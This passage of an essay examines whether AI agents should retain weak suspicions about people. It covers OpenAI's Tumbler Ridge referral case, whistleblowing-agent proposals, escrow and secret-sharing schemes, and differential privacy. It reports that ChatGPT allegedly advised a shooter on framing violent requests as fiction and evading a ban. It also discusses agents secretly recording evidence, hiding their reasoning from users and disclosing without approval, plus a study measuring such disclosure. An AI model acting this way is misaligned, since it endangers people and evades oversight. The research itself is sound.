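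O'Leary described a looser referral rule. OpenAI no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence before it treats a risk as imminent and credible, because users might not discuss all of these in a chat. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

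OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) repeats the new rule and puts more weight on patterns. The company argues that a message that seems harmless alone may point to something worse within a long conversation or across several conversations. Reviewers therefore look at behaviour over time as well as the flagged text. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal a ban, but they have no similar chance to contest a flag that reviewers dismissed as low risk, because nothing alerts them to it. OpenAI also gives no deadline for deleting such flags.

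More serious allegations followed in September, when the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it presented as details of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. They included the chatbot's vivid description of a shotgun's effectiveness in a classroom and its advice to present violent requests as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), which noted that the magazine did not describe its sources. The chatbot reportedly also gave tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the attack. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI systems do, according to The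 Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report, which alleged that in the months before the attack ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had engaged in graphic violent fantasies.

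### Storage, linking or the threshold

Storage does not seem to have been the main failure in the Tumbler Ridge case, though supporters of retention might cite it as their clearest example. In February 2026, OpenAI still had enough information to connect the banned account with the suspect and to judge the account under new criteria.

The threshold better explains why the company made no referral. According to O'Leary, the June conversations alone would now justify calling the police. A company with no long-term memory of its users could have made the referral on the day it closed the account.

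An operator that deletes every case below its threshold cannot review those cases if it later decides the threshold was wrong. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

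OpenAI also failed to link the second account to the banned one. If it had, it could have closed the new account, and reviewers would have known that someone banned over violence had come back. To recognise returning users, a company must keep some record of the people it bans and compare new users with that record. Everyone who opens an account therefore has to give up some identifying information, though most of them have done nothing wrong.

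Detection may also have been weak on the second account. If the conversations described in the autumn took place there, several were alarming enough to deserve a flag even without knowledge of the earlier ban. OpenAI's commitment to reassess its automated thresholds would help with this, but remembering weak signals would not.

No one knows what the police would have done with a referral in June. O'Leary also doesn't say how many other accounts would meet the looser referral criteria. Without that number, we can't tell how many people writing a thriller or venting anger would be reported to the police for each real threat. Tumbler Ridge gives an operator good reason to review its threshold and to link accounts after a serious violation, but much less reason to keep every slight oddity about every user.

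### Agents that gather evidence at work

*AIs as Whistleblowers* (2026) applies the argument to agents inside AI companies. As AI takes over research and development there, human employees may no longer see the work closely enough to spot theft or a breach of safety rules. Those who spot misconduct may stay silent because whistleblowing can ruin a career. The essay proposes that agents already deployed for other jobs should report misconduct they come across, and that developers should train them to do it well. It offers draft instructions for such agents, with two worked cases.

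In the first example, an assistant that monitors AI use across the company notices that someone has changed a safety evaluation to skip three test cases. The note on the change reads "remove flaky tests", meaning tests that pass or fail unpredictably. This could be sabotage or routine maintenance. The assistant finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that a ticket documents the problem, and that better tests have replaced the old ones. It doesn't file a report, but it records the investigation in a scratchpad in case the user asks.

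The scratchpad records a cleared suspicion and its explanation, much as a line in the expense file records the taxi firm's mistake. Another agent that noticed the missing tests would save work by reading the note. The example doesn't specify how long to keep the note or whether others can find it by searching for the engineers' names.

In the second case, the assistant is reading a user's earlier conversations for background to a task. It finds that, in three separate sessions, the user asked it to leave a known evaluation failure out of an incident report, to soften the description of dangerous behaviour in a system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks), and to prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradict the company's own data on the incident. The first two requests might pass as clumsy editing, but together with the third they suggest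 an effort to mislead the auditors.

Under the proposal, the assistant does not mention what it has found, and it finishes the current task if that task is legitimate. It records the evidence in a privileged workspace that whistleblowing reviewers and the company's AI monitors can open but the user cannot. It also tries to keep its reasoning out of anything the user might read, because a guilty user who knew about the finding could destroy evidence or invent an excuse.

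The stored conversations were enough to reveal the pattern here, though the assistant had made no note of suspicion after the first or second request. A company can therefore get part of the benefit of retention by keeping work records for ordinary reasons, as it does with expense claims. Once the assistant has written up the three requests, however, it has created a dossier on the user that is deliberately hidden from them. An innocent user might have explained that the failed evaluation was faulty. Under the draft instructions, the assistant should consider whether it lacks context that only the user has, but it can hardly ask for that context without revealing its suspicion.

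*AIs as Whistleblowers* lists several drawbacks to its proposal. Agents may have less context than employees and judge evidence less reliably, so they could file so many false reports that real ones get missed. A misaligned agent might use the secret workspace to scheme, so the proposal gives monitors access to it. Colleagues could plant evidence to damage one another, and the company could quietly sabotage the reporting channel. Even accurate reporting might make staff distrust the tools they work with. Companies may refuse to adopt the idea because an agent that reports them could cost them money. The benefit is also uncertain, since ordinary AI monitoring might catch the same misconduct. Whistleblowing could still help if someone had compromised the monitor or the team that runs it.

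The essay's answer on privacy is less convincing outside its own setting. It argues that the extra intrusion is probably small, because agents act only within permissions they already have and AI companies already plan far more extensive monitoring. Most offices have no such plans. Permission to open a file is different from permission to remember it. The office agent may read the taxi receipt to draw up a budget, but that does not settle whether it may keep the receipt as evidence about the employee.

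### When an agent may report someone

In the position paper *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) also want agents to be able to blow the whistle, but only under rules that an institution sets and enforces. They count only disclosures about an agent's producer, the organisation that makes or deploys it, as whistleblowing. They treat disclosures about its user, the person it serves, as exceptions to confidentiality, which need their own justification, and warn against "random snitching".

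The scheme checks each disclosure in turn. A candidate must break a duty of secrecy, go through an authorised reporting channel and concern the producer. To count as protected whistleblowing it must also satisfy four conditions:

privileged access ∧ a real claim of wrongdoing ∧ consistency with the evidence ∧ correct procedure

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failure is enough to deny protection. Consistency means that the claim is coherent and that no highly reliable evidence, such as a log or sensor record, contradicts it. Correct procedure means starting with internal compliance, unless the case is urgent enough to go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. A case can also go to one of them if internal compliance fails to act within the policy's limits. The institution may punish an agent's disclosure if it goes outside the ordinary conversation, breaks secrecy and fails any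 of these tests.

This scheme protects the identity of whoever makes the report. A pseudonym replaces the reporter's name, and only designated investigators can look up the real one, with a log of every access. The scheme gives no equivalent protection to the person or company under suspicion, although the rules restrict who can read the disclosed material.

The employee with the taxi receipt is clearly not the producer, so the scheme gives the agent no whistleblowing protection for reporting the fare. The user with the three conversations is harder to classify, because if the company wanted the auditors misled, the wrongdoing is the producer's. The agent may be unable to tell whether an employee is acting alone or following orders.

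Slavkovik and colleagues attach evidence to each event but don't set rules for collecting it over months. An agent that reports a pattern needs the earlier signs in that evidence, so someone still has to decide which weak observations to keep before anyone expects to make a report. They argue for a very high degree of privacy protection in homes, even though smart home devices can already draw conclusions about the people inside. They discuss a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room.

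### Whether agents judge well enough

The retention view assumes that something sensible will happen when a pattern emerges. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to apparent misconduct. They gave language models tools and a task in varied, realistic scenarios, and staged wrongdoing in the material the agents worked with. Nobody told the agents to report it. The researchers counted how often an agent disclosed its suspicion to someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge.

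The reporting rate differed widely between model families. It rose substantially when the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the agent to act morally. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, and when more tools and a detailed workflow gave them obvious things to do other than report. The researchers used questions and probes of the models' internal activity to check whether the agents had recognised the scenarios as tests. They found less such recognition than in comparable earlier work, which makes the results a more credible guide to real behaviour.

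These findings are serious for anyone who wants agents to act on accumulated evidence, because a line in the prompt or a longer to-do list can change whether an agent reports, when the strength of the evidence should decide. But the rates measure how readily agents report, and are weak evidence of how well they judge. A test of judgement would need to include innocent scenarios that look like wrongdoing, such as the flaky tests, and count false accusations as well as missed wrongdoing.

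Developers have reason to be cautious in the meantime. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, which describes whistleblowing as unintended behaviour. Anthropic recommends against giving such models powerful tools where they may see what a reasonable person could take for evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing. The essay argues in response that nobody has yet trained models to report well, and that they may improve once developers try.

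The case for retention can also hold when an agent is a poor judge of what to report, because the agent can record an observation and leave the decision to a person. Schools do this when staff record low-level concerns for a headteacher to review. If finance reviewed the agent's notes every quarter, the agent would never have to decide whether two duplicate fares amount to fraud.

But the agent would still decide what to write down, and the same influences may affect that choice. An agent working on a complex budget might overlook one employee's duplicate receipt, then record a colleague's during an easier task. The reviewer would see a duplicate in only one file and might conclude that the two employees had behaved differently. Agrawal and colleagues studied disclosure rather than routine note-taking, so this is a conjecture, but an operator could test it by giving its agent the same receipt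 during tasks of different difficulty.

Recording can itself count as misconduct by the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues quote a definition from Agrawal and colleagues in which attempted whistleblowing includes saving incriminating correspondence to an unsanctioned place without the user's approval or knowledge. The privileged workspace in *AIs as Whistleblowers* falls outside this definition only because the company has authorised it. An office agent that started a private file on the employee in May, without a rule allowing it, would be doing what the researchers set out to detect.

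## The case for keeping them sealed, counted or time-limited

If the office agent notes the duplicate taxi receipt for finance to review later, the company holds a readable note about the employee until then. On the restricted-retention view, the company can catch a pattern without anyone, including the agent, being able to read the individual observations in it. The note would exist, but an October search about a company credit card could not return it. Proposed methods include a trusted go-between who holds sealed complaints, cryptography, deliberately noisy counts, and rules about what may enter a file and when it must be removed.

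### Matching escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something and hands it over only under conditions fixed in advance. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) applies this idea to sexual harassment complaints. A victim deposits a complaint with an escrow service, which keeps it confidential until someone else deposits one against the same person. The service then forwards both to the authorities.

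The design addresses the risk of being the first to accuse someone. A lone accusation rarely succeeds and exposes the accuser to attack, so several victims of one person may each stay silent. Under an escrow, accusers don't know whether their complaint is the first or the second. The complaints also become more credible, because the second accuser can't have copied an unpublished complaint. An AI agent has no fear of going first, but the employee with the taxi receipt would benefit from the rule that a lone complaint stays sealed.

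Ayres and Unkovic prefer one trigger for everybody, normally two complaints, to letting each depositor choose. Suppose five people accuse the same professor in turn, and ask for 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 complaints respectively before release. After the fourth deposit, no complaint is released, even though one person asked for only two, because the other three set higher triggers. The fifth deposit releases four of the complaints, because there are now four people who each asked for four or fewer.

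The scheme has drawbacks. Some complaints are never matched and stay locked for good, so one-time offenders escape. Authorities may also start to discount complaints that arrive alone, which would in effect allow everyone a first offence. Ayres and Unkovic cite a study of 92 labour arbitration cases in which harassers had 2.3 targets on average, so matches should be fairly common for harassment, but there is no comparable figure for duplicate taxi fares.

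Escrow also puts the accused at a disadvantage, because the complaint preserves the accuser's fresh account while the accused hears of it years later and has to rely on memory. Ayres and Unkovic suggest a second escrow in which people can deposit their own version of an incident in case someone complains. They expect escrows to do more good than harm where much wrongdoing goes unreported, many wrongdoers repeat it, few complaints are false, and the accused have this option. The employee could use the second escrow only after learning that a duplicate exists.

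They also sketch a "suspicion escrow", which comes closer to a sub-threshold observation. Friends who each suspect that a married person is having an affair could deposit their suspicions, and the escrow would disclose them to the other spouse only if enough friends agreed and that spouse had asked to be told.

### How Callisto seals a complaint

An ordinary escrow service can read what it holds. Callisto, a non-profit that runs a reporting platform for sexual assault, uses cryptography to prevent this. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe a protocol with a threshold of two:

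1. The victim enters an unambiguous identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or email address. The victim's browser and a key server together turn it into a long random-looking number, which is always the same for the same identifier. The server never sees the identifier itself.
2. From that number the browser calculates a slope *a*, a key *k* and a matching label.
3. The browser turns the victim's account number into a number *U* and computes *s* = *aU* + *k*. The pair (*U*, *s*) is one point on a line that belongs to this perpetrator.
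4. The browser encrypts the victim's account of the incident so that opening it requires *k*. It locks the point so that only a lawyer outside Callisto can read it, and sends everything to a database with the label.
5. The database looks for equal labels. When two victims have named the same person, the lawyer unlocks their two points, works out the line through them, and finds *k* where the line crosses the vertical axis. With *k*, the lawyer can read both accounts.

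Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so the lawyer can learn nothing about *k* from one complaint. If a victim reports the same person twice from one account, the second report produces the same point, so the file stays sealed.

With that last safeguard, the office's file would never open. One agent makes all the deposits, so every duplicate receipt the employee submitted would produce the same point. The company could calculate *U* from the receipt number instead. The March receipt would then produce only one point even if the agent found it ten times, and a different duplicated receipt would produce a second. Unlike in Callisto, though, the two points would not come from independent witnesses. An agent that misreads one scanned receipt may misread the next in the same way.

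### Secret sharing with a threshold of three

Callisto's line is the simplest case of secret sharing, a technique that splits a key into pieces called shares. Two points determine a line and three determine a parabola, so replacing the line with a parabola raises the threshold from two shares to three.

Suppose the key to a sealed file is 5. A program picks a random parabola that has the height 5 at *x* = 0, for example *y* = 5 + 2*x* + *x*². The shares are points on it:

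| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 8 | 13 | 20 | 29 |

Anyone with the first three shares can recover the key:

key = 3 × 8 − 3 × 13 + 20 = 5

Someone with only the first two shares can work out that the key is 24 − 39 + (third share), which is the third share minus 15. Every possible third share gives a different key. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes all of these keys equally likely, so two shares don't narrow the range of possible keys. The fourth share works as well as any other, and a program can issue as many as it needs. If each duplicate claim added one share, finance could open the employee's file after the third claim.

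### Apple's photo-scanning design

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to use this technique to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that customers upload to iCloud. As Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the system, each device would hold an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Before uploading a photo, the device would compare the photo's fingerprint with the list, in a way that hid the result from the device and its owner, and attach an encrypted "safety voucher". Apple could open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account had passed a threshold number of matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to a US child-protection organisation.

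Apple (2021) set its first threshold at 30 matches. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, the fingerprinting produced three false matches. Apple assumed an error rate about 33 times higher, one in a million, and chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. At that error rate, a library of a million innocent photos would contain about one false match, and if errors were independent of one another, it would almost never contain 30.

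Apple also wanted to hide the match count of any account below the threshold. Devices would replace some real vouchers with synthetic ones that held only noise, and Apple's servers could not tell the two apart until the account passed the threshold. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* objected that Apple promised "some uncertainty" about the count but never stated how much.

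The wider objection was that such a system could look for other things. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that scanning on people's own devices endangers everyone's privacy and security, and that it can fail, be evaded and be abused. Apple had already said that it would refuse to add other kinds of image and would accept only fingerprints that child-safety organisations under at least two governments had supplied independently.

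Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and the following year explained why, using its critics' argument. It said that scanning could give data thieves new openings, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), it also warned of a "slippery slope" and asked how users could be sure that nobody had redirected the tool towards political activity or religion.

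None of these reasons is an objection to the threshold itself. A threshold limits how soon someone can open a file, but not what goes into it. A company whose agent seals duplicate receipts in May could tell it in June to seal sick notes or emails to a trade union, and a threshold of three would work just as well for those.

### Private counting

Another approach gives up on opening individual files and keeps only a count, with enough random noise to hide whether any particular person is in it. Differential privacy makes this precise. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

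Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If e^ε is 2, no result is more than twice as likely with the employee's duplicate in the data as without it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and needs more noise.

This definition covers published results. A pan-private algorithm extends the same limit to the counter's memory, so someone who breaks in once and reads it learns hardly more than a reader of the results. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees. The agent first tosses a fair coin for each of them and stores a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. When it sees a duplicate claim, it replaces that employee's digit with a new one from a biased coin that gives a 1 three times in four. An intruder who finds a 1 beside the employee's name can't tell which coin produced it. A 1 is one and a half times as likely after a duplicate, and a 0 is half as likely, so e^ε is 2.

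Finance can still estimate how many employees have filed a duplicate. With none, about 1,000 digits would be 1, and every four employees with a duplicate add one more on average. The estimate is therefore

employees with a duplicate ≈ 4 × (number of 1s − 1,000)

The published estimate also needs fresh noise, or an intruder who had seen the memory could compare the two. The coin tosses alone produce a typical error of about 90 employees, or 4.5% of the staff. If 40 people had really filed duplicates, the estimate could easily be 120 or minus 40. The method suits large populations better. With 200,000 employees, the typical error is about 900, which is less than 0.5% of the staff.

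If a count is updated regularly and goes from 12 to 13 on the day the employee files a claim, anyone watching can guess why. Differential privacy under continual observation protects the whole sequence of totals. The simplest method adds noise to each day's count and sums the noisy counts. With e^ε at 2, the typical error of the total is about 33 duplicates after 256 working days, and it grows with the square root of the number of updates, reaching about 520 after 65,536. Another method, better for long sequences, stores noisy sums for single days, pairs of days, blocks of four and so on, and builds each total from a few blocks. Its typical error after 65,536 updates is at most about 140. These errors are for hiding a single duplicate. Hiding ten duplicates by one employee requires ten times as much noise.

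Noisy counts are useful for finding faults that affect many people. If a large company's tally showed several thousand duplicates from one taxi firm, finance would suspect the firm's billing system. Ayres and Unkovic suggest a similar use for totals in an escrow. Seven complaints against seven different professors in a mathematics department can justify action on the department even if none justifies action against a professor. They warn that a small department's total can identify someone when it rises by one just after an incident. Adding noise to the total prevents this.

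But a private count can't identify an employee who keeps filing duplicates, even though the company asked to hear about repeated irregularities. A result that singled out one employee would depend heavily on that employee's data, and the definition of a private count rules that out. In the coin scheme, a second duplicate only adds another digit drawn from the same biased coin.

### Entry standards and expiry dates

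The United States restricts some police intelligence files by regulation, without any cryptography. The rule, 28 CFR Part 23, covers criminal intelligence systems that run on certain federal grants. NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation* allows such a system to keep intelligence on someone only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime. Reasonable suspicion requires enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a "reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity. The system may not keep information about political, religious or social views unless it relates directly to the crime.

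Each record also expires within five years unless someone first checks that it still meets the entry test. Each time a record is kept, it must show who reviewed it, when, and why they kept it. The British police never gave John Catt such a reason. A record that passes review starts a new period, so it can remain indefinitely if it keeps passing. The system must destroy information that is misleading, obsolete or otherwise unreliable.

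The Office of Justice Programs' *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2008) proposed extending the five-year limit to ten years and not counting time a suspect spent in prison. The reasons were that terrorists may plan for longer than five years and that new technology made it possible to store and analyse old records. The limit in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) was still five years.

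The entry test has proved easier to get round. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1999) allowed systems to hold the names of people who don't meet the test if those names help to identify a suspect or bear on the suspect's crimes. The federal government also set up a separate channel for reports of suspicious activity, with a lower standard. Five Californian men sued over it in 2014. According to Courthouse News, they said they had ended up on a terrorism list for things like practising their religion, buying computers or, in one case, waiting for their mother at a station. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gill v. Department of Justice* records their argument that the channel conflicted with Part 23 because it let agencies keep and share information without reasonable suspicion. According to Justia's *Gill v. DOJ*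 (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the lower standard and accepted the government's explanation of why the two kinds of information differ.

A company could repeat this without meaning to if its rule covered the agent's memory but not the log.

An entry test also misses patterns made up entirely of minor observations, such as unexplained duplicates, because the agent would discard each one as it arrived. The test works better for allegations as serious as those against Ian Huntley.

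### Separating the name from the memory

It is hard for an agent to keep some memories useful while putting others out of its own reach. In *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) built a memory system, SP-Mem, that does this for a user's private details. When the user mentions an email address, a diagnosis or a bank account, SP-Mem recognises it as one of 37 types of private detail and writes a sanitised version into searchable memory. It may replace a name with an alias, mask all but the end of a number, turn an exact income into a range, or make a phrase more general. It puts the exact value in a protected store, and a separate layer of keys links that value to the sanitised version. SP-Mem then checks whether each request needs an exact value. If so, it asks the user for consent, and without consent it answers from the sanitised memory alone.

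The researchers tested SP-Mem on 100 invented users with 2,100 past conversations and 5,400 requests. It detected 99.2% of the private values before storage. On requests that needed only the user's preferences, such as a taste in food, SP-Mem revealed an exact private value in 0.33% of its answers, compared with 16% for an assistant given the full history. When users refused consent, SP-Mem still revealed such a value in about 1.2% of answers. Sanitising reduced answer quality only slightly. In pairwise comparisons after a refusal, another language model rated SP-Mem's answers as good as or better than each rival's more than 86% of the time. SP-Mem used under a third of the text that the full history required, though somewhat more than the other memory systems.

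These results show that an agent can work well from memories with the exact details removed. The leak test counted only exact values, so it doesn't establish that the details are safe. Wang and colleagues note that someone might still identify a person from generalised facts or draw inferences over several exchanges.

SP-Mem also protects the user rather than the employee with the taxi receipt, because the user is the one who gives consent. If a sales manager asks about the receipt and clicks "allow", SP-Mem reveals the employee's name. The list of private types includes names and transactions but not suspicions, so searchable memory might still contain a note that someone in sales claimed a €30–40 taxi fare twice. In a department of six, that note would come close to identifying the employee.

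The separation is still worth borrowing with a different lock. The office agent could work like this:

- It fills in a short form with the kind of irregularity, the amount, the month and the receipt number, and adds its doubts in a sentence.
- A key service outside the finance department turns the employee's staff number into a matching label and a share, as in Callisto.
- The agent stores the form encrypted under that label. It deletes its working note, and the company removes the passage from the session transcript and the log.
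- If three different receipts match within twelve months, a finance reviewer can open the forms and must ask the employee about them.
- A form that is still unmatched after twelve months expires.

### The taxi receipt under seal

In May the agent seals the duplicate. In October, when it searches its memory while handling the credit-card request, it finds nothing about the duplicate because its memory contains no readable text about it. If the employee files further duplicates in July and September, the reviewer sees all three together, with the agent's doubts attached. Sealing answers the main complaint about stored suspicions, that they affect unrelated decisions, and still reveals the pattern the company asked for.

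How often it would expose honest people depends on the threshold and the expiry date together. Suppose an honest employee files a duplicate by accident once every two years on average, and that these accidents are independent. The share of honest employees whose forms would open is then:

| Duplicates needed to open the forms | Forms kept for one year | Forms kept for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 71% |
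| 3 | 1.4% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 24% |

With a threshold of three and a one-year limit, about 29 of 2,000 honest employees would have to explain themselves in a given year. If the company kept the forms for five years, nearly half would, because ordinary mistakes pile up. A threshold therefore protects people only if the forms also expire. However, a cheat who files one duplicate fare claim every six months would never reach three in a year. Apple could choose a threshold of 30 because it had measured its error rate, and the company would have to measure its own before choosing sensibly. A count also ignores how suspicious each duplicate is, which a running evidence score would include.

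Once the agent has sealed its note about the receipt, it can't read or correct the note when the taxi firm's apology arrives in June. The second escrow that Ayres and Unkovic propose for the accused could solve this. The agent could seal the apology under the same label and receipt number, and the reviewer would discount any duplicate that came with an explanation. Better still, the system could remove an explained receipt from the count, so that it never helped to open the file.

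The employee also hears nothing until the third match. By September they may struggle to remember what happened to a taxi receipt in March. The one-year limit keeps this delay short but doesn't remove it.

### Free text, thresholds and keys

Most of what an agent notices has no unique identifier to match on. Callisto requires phone numbers, email addresses and social media links because names are ambiguous, and it matches reports only by who did something. Ayres and Unkovic found it harder to match reports by what the person did. If one student reports a professor's crude jokes in lectures and another reports a demand for sex in return for a grade, forwarding both would leave the second student almost as exposed as if she had complained alone. An agent constantly faces the problem of deciding which observations are alike. "Said she would regret it" and "was waiting by her car again" may belong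 together, but a program would have to read both to see it, which sealing prevents.

A partial reply is to assign each observation a category before sealing it. NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* recommends that police intelligence systems require set fields for every submission, such as the subject's name, the type of criminal activity, and sensitivity and confidence levels. An agent could file both remarks under "possible intimidation of a colleague" and seal its own wording. It would sometimes choose the wrong category, and it could not match observations that fit no category. The method works best for duplicate receipts, which a yearly check of the expense files would find anyway, and worst for remarks that leave no other trace.

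Another objection is that whoever sets the threshold can lower it, but cryptography protects entries already in the store. Forms that the agent sealed with a threshold of three stay sealed if management later lowers it to two, because two points don't determine a parabola. The lower threshold would apply only to new forms, and staff could see the change if the company published its threshold, as Apple promised to do for each version of its software.

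A dishonest company can open an employee's file without lowering the threshold, because it controls the agent and can have it deposit two invented duplicate receipts. Ayres and Unkovic would let the escrow service read matched complaints and hold back any that look like bad faith, and a reviewer who finds no such receipts in the expense files could do the same. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a protocol that makes false accusations traceable and keeps the identity of the accused confidential. Tracing helps much less against a culprit who runs the system than against a malicious colleague.

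Lastly, anyone with the keys can unseal a file. The secret on Callisto's key server is its most sensitive, because a thief could use it to test possible perpetrators one by one and find out who appears in the records. Testing every staff number in an office of 2,000 would take very little time. Rajan and colleagues split this secret between two servers with different administrators and limit how fast anyone can query them. No Callisto employee can decrypt a complaint, and the outside lawyers can do so only after a match. This arrangement was designed partly with court orders in mind. An expiry date also helps if the system destroys the key along with the form, because copies in old backups then become unreadable.

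All of this assumes that the company can't reach the keys. Ayres and Unkovic want the escrow service to be legally separate from the employer, and they name embezzlement as something employers would press it to reveal. If a company runs the agent, the key service and the database, only its own promise stops it from looking. An outside service would make that promise enforceable. That may be worth the money for complaints of harassment or threats, but for taxi fares of €38 it would probably cost more than the fraud it uncovered.

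## When weak observations add up to evidence

A rule that opens a sealed file after three duplicate receipts gives every duplicate the same weight, even though one with an altered date is much more suspicious than one from a taxi firm with a faulty billing system. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of an observation if the suspicion is true by its probability if the suspicion is false. If cheats submit an odd receipt in 6% of weeks and honest employees in 2%, an odd receipt has a likelihood ratio of 3. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 counts in the employee's favour.

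The probability of guilt also depends on how common cheating is in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society's forensic section, illustrates the rule with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90. That result shortens the odds against illness from 999 to 1 to about 11 to 1. A patient who tests positive is therefore still much more likely to be well than ill.

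With several observations, the ratios multiply, provided that the observations are independent once we fix whether the person is guilty. For an honest employee, an odd receipt in May must make another in July neither more nor less likely, and the same must hold for a cheat. The probability of seeing both is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratio for both is the product of the two ratios:

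posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Two receipts with a ratio of 3 each give 9, and five give 243. The retention view depends on this growth.

### Five odd receipts in a year

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 cheat on their expenses. Each week, an honest employee has a 2% chance of submitting an odd receipt, and a cheat has a 6% chance. Over 50 working weeks, about 32 honest employees and about 2 cheats will submit odd receipts in five or more weeks. If finance investigated all 34, most of the people it questioned would be honest.

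Now take one employee with exactly five odd weeks. Each odd week has a ratio of 3. Each of the 45 quiet weeks is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, because cheats have slightly fewer quiet weeks. For the whole year:

likelihood ratio = 3⁵ × (0.94/0.98)⁴⁵ ≈ 243 × 0.153 ≈ 37

The prior odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The posterior odds are therefore about 37 to 999, which makes the probability of guilt a little under 4%.

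A memory that kept only the odd weeks would leave out the factor of 0.153. The ratio would then be 243 and the probability of guilt about 20%, more than five times the correct figure, even though every entry in the memory was accurate.

| Odd weeks out of 50 | Ratio, full record | Probability of guilt | Ratio, odd weeks only | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.04% | 3 | 0.3% |
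| 2 | 1.2 | 0.12% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 37 | 3.6% | 243 | 20% |
| 8 | 1,140 | 53% | 6,561 | 87% |

An employee with one odd receipt in 50 weeks is less likely than the average colleague to be a cheat, because a cheat would usually have produced more. But an agent that stores only suspicious items is biased against the employee. It would triple the odds of guilt after that one receipt, and it could never lower them because it stores nothing that would count in the employee's favor. About 64% of honest employees would have at least one suspicious item on file after a year.

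The company can remove this bias by recording how many weeks the agent checked, so that a reader sees "5 odd weeks out of 50". It doesn't need to store the forty-five ordinary weeks in detail. An agent that notes the duplicate taxi receipt should also count the claims in which it found nothing wrong.

The last row of the table gives less support to the retention view. Someone is more likely than not to be cheating only once eight of their weeks have looked odd, and fewer than one cheat in a hundred reaches eight in a year. With signals this weak, even a complete and fair record would rarely identify a cheat.

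### When suspicion decides what counts

The calculation assumes that whoever sorts weeks into odd and quiet uses the same standard for everybody. In practice, a first suspicion can change the standard. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital where deaths double from 100 to 200 a year after a nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to the nurse. Unbiased experts would call a tenth of the deaths suspicious, which gives 10 before and 20 after. If experts who know about the suspicion instead call 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones suspicious, the counts become 5 and 30, and the nurse appears to have caused a sixfold increase in suspicious deaths.

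Something similar happened to Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse convicted of several murders in 2003. After a child in her care died suddenly, hospital officials classed eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. A criminologist told the court that the probability of so many events on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. This figure was the product of three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Since it can't exceed 1, including another hospital's p-value almost always makes the product smaller, even if the nurse's record there was ordinary. The odd-weeks-only memory has the same fault. According to Green and colleagues, the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

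An office agent that has stored the duplicate from May might likewise read a late claim in August as a second sign of dishonesty, but ignore the same lateness in a colleague. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopted another source's error more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible, which suggests that this bias is a reasonable concern. Green and colleagues recommend withholding potentially biasing facts from the people who classify the evidence. The agent could do the same by judging each receipt without seeing the employee's name or earlier notes.

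### Observations that overlap

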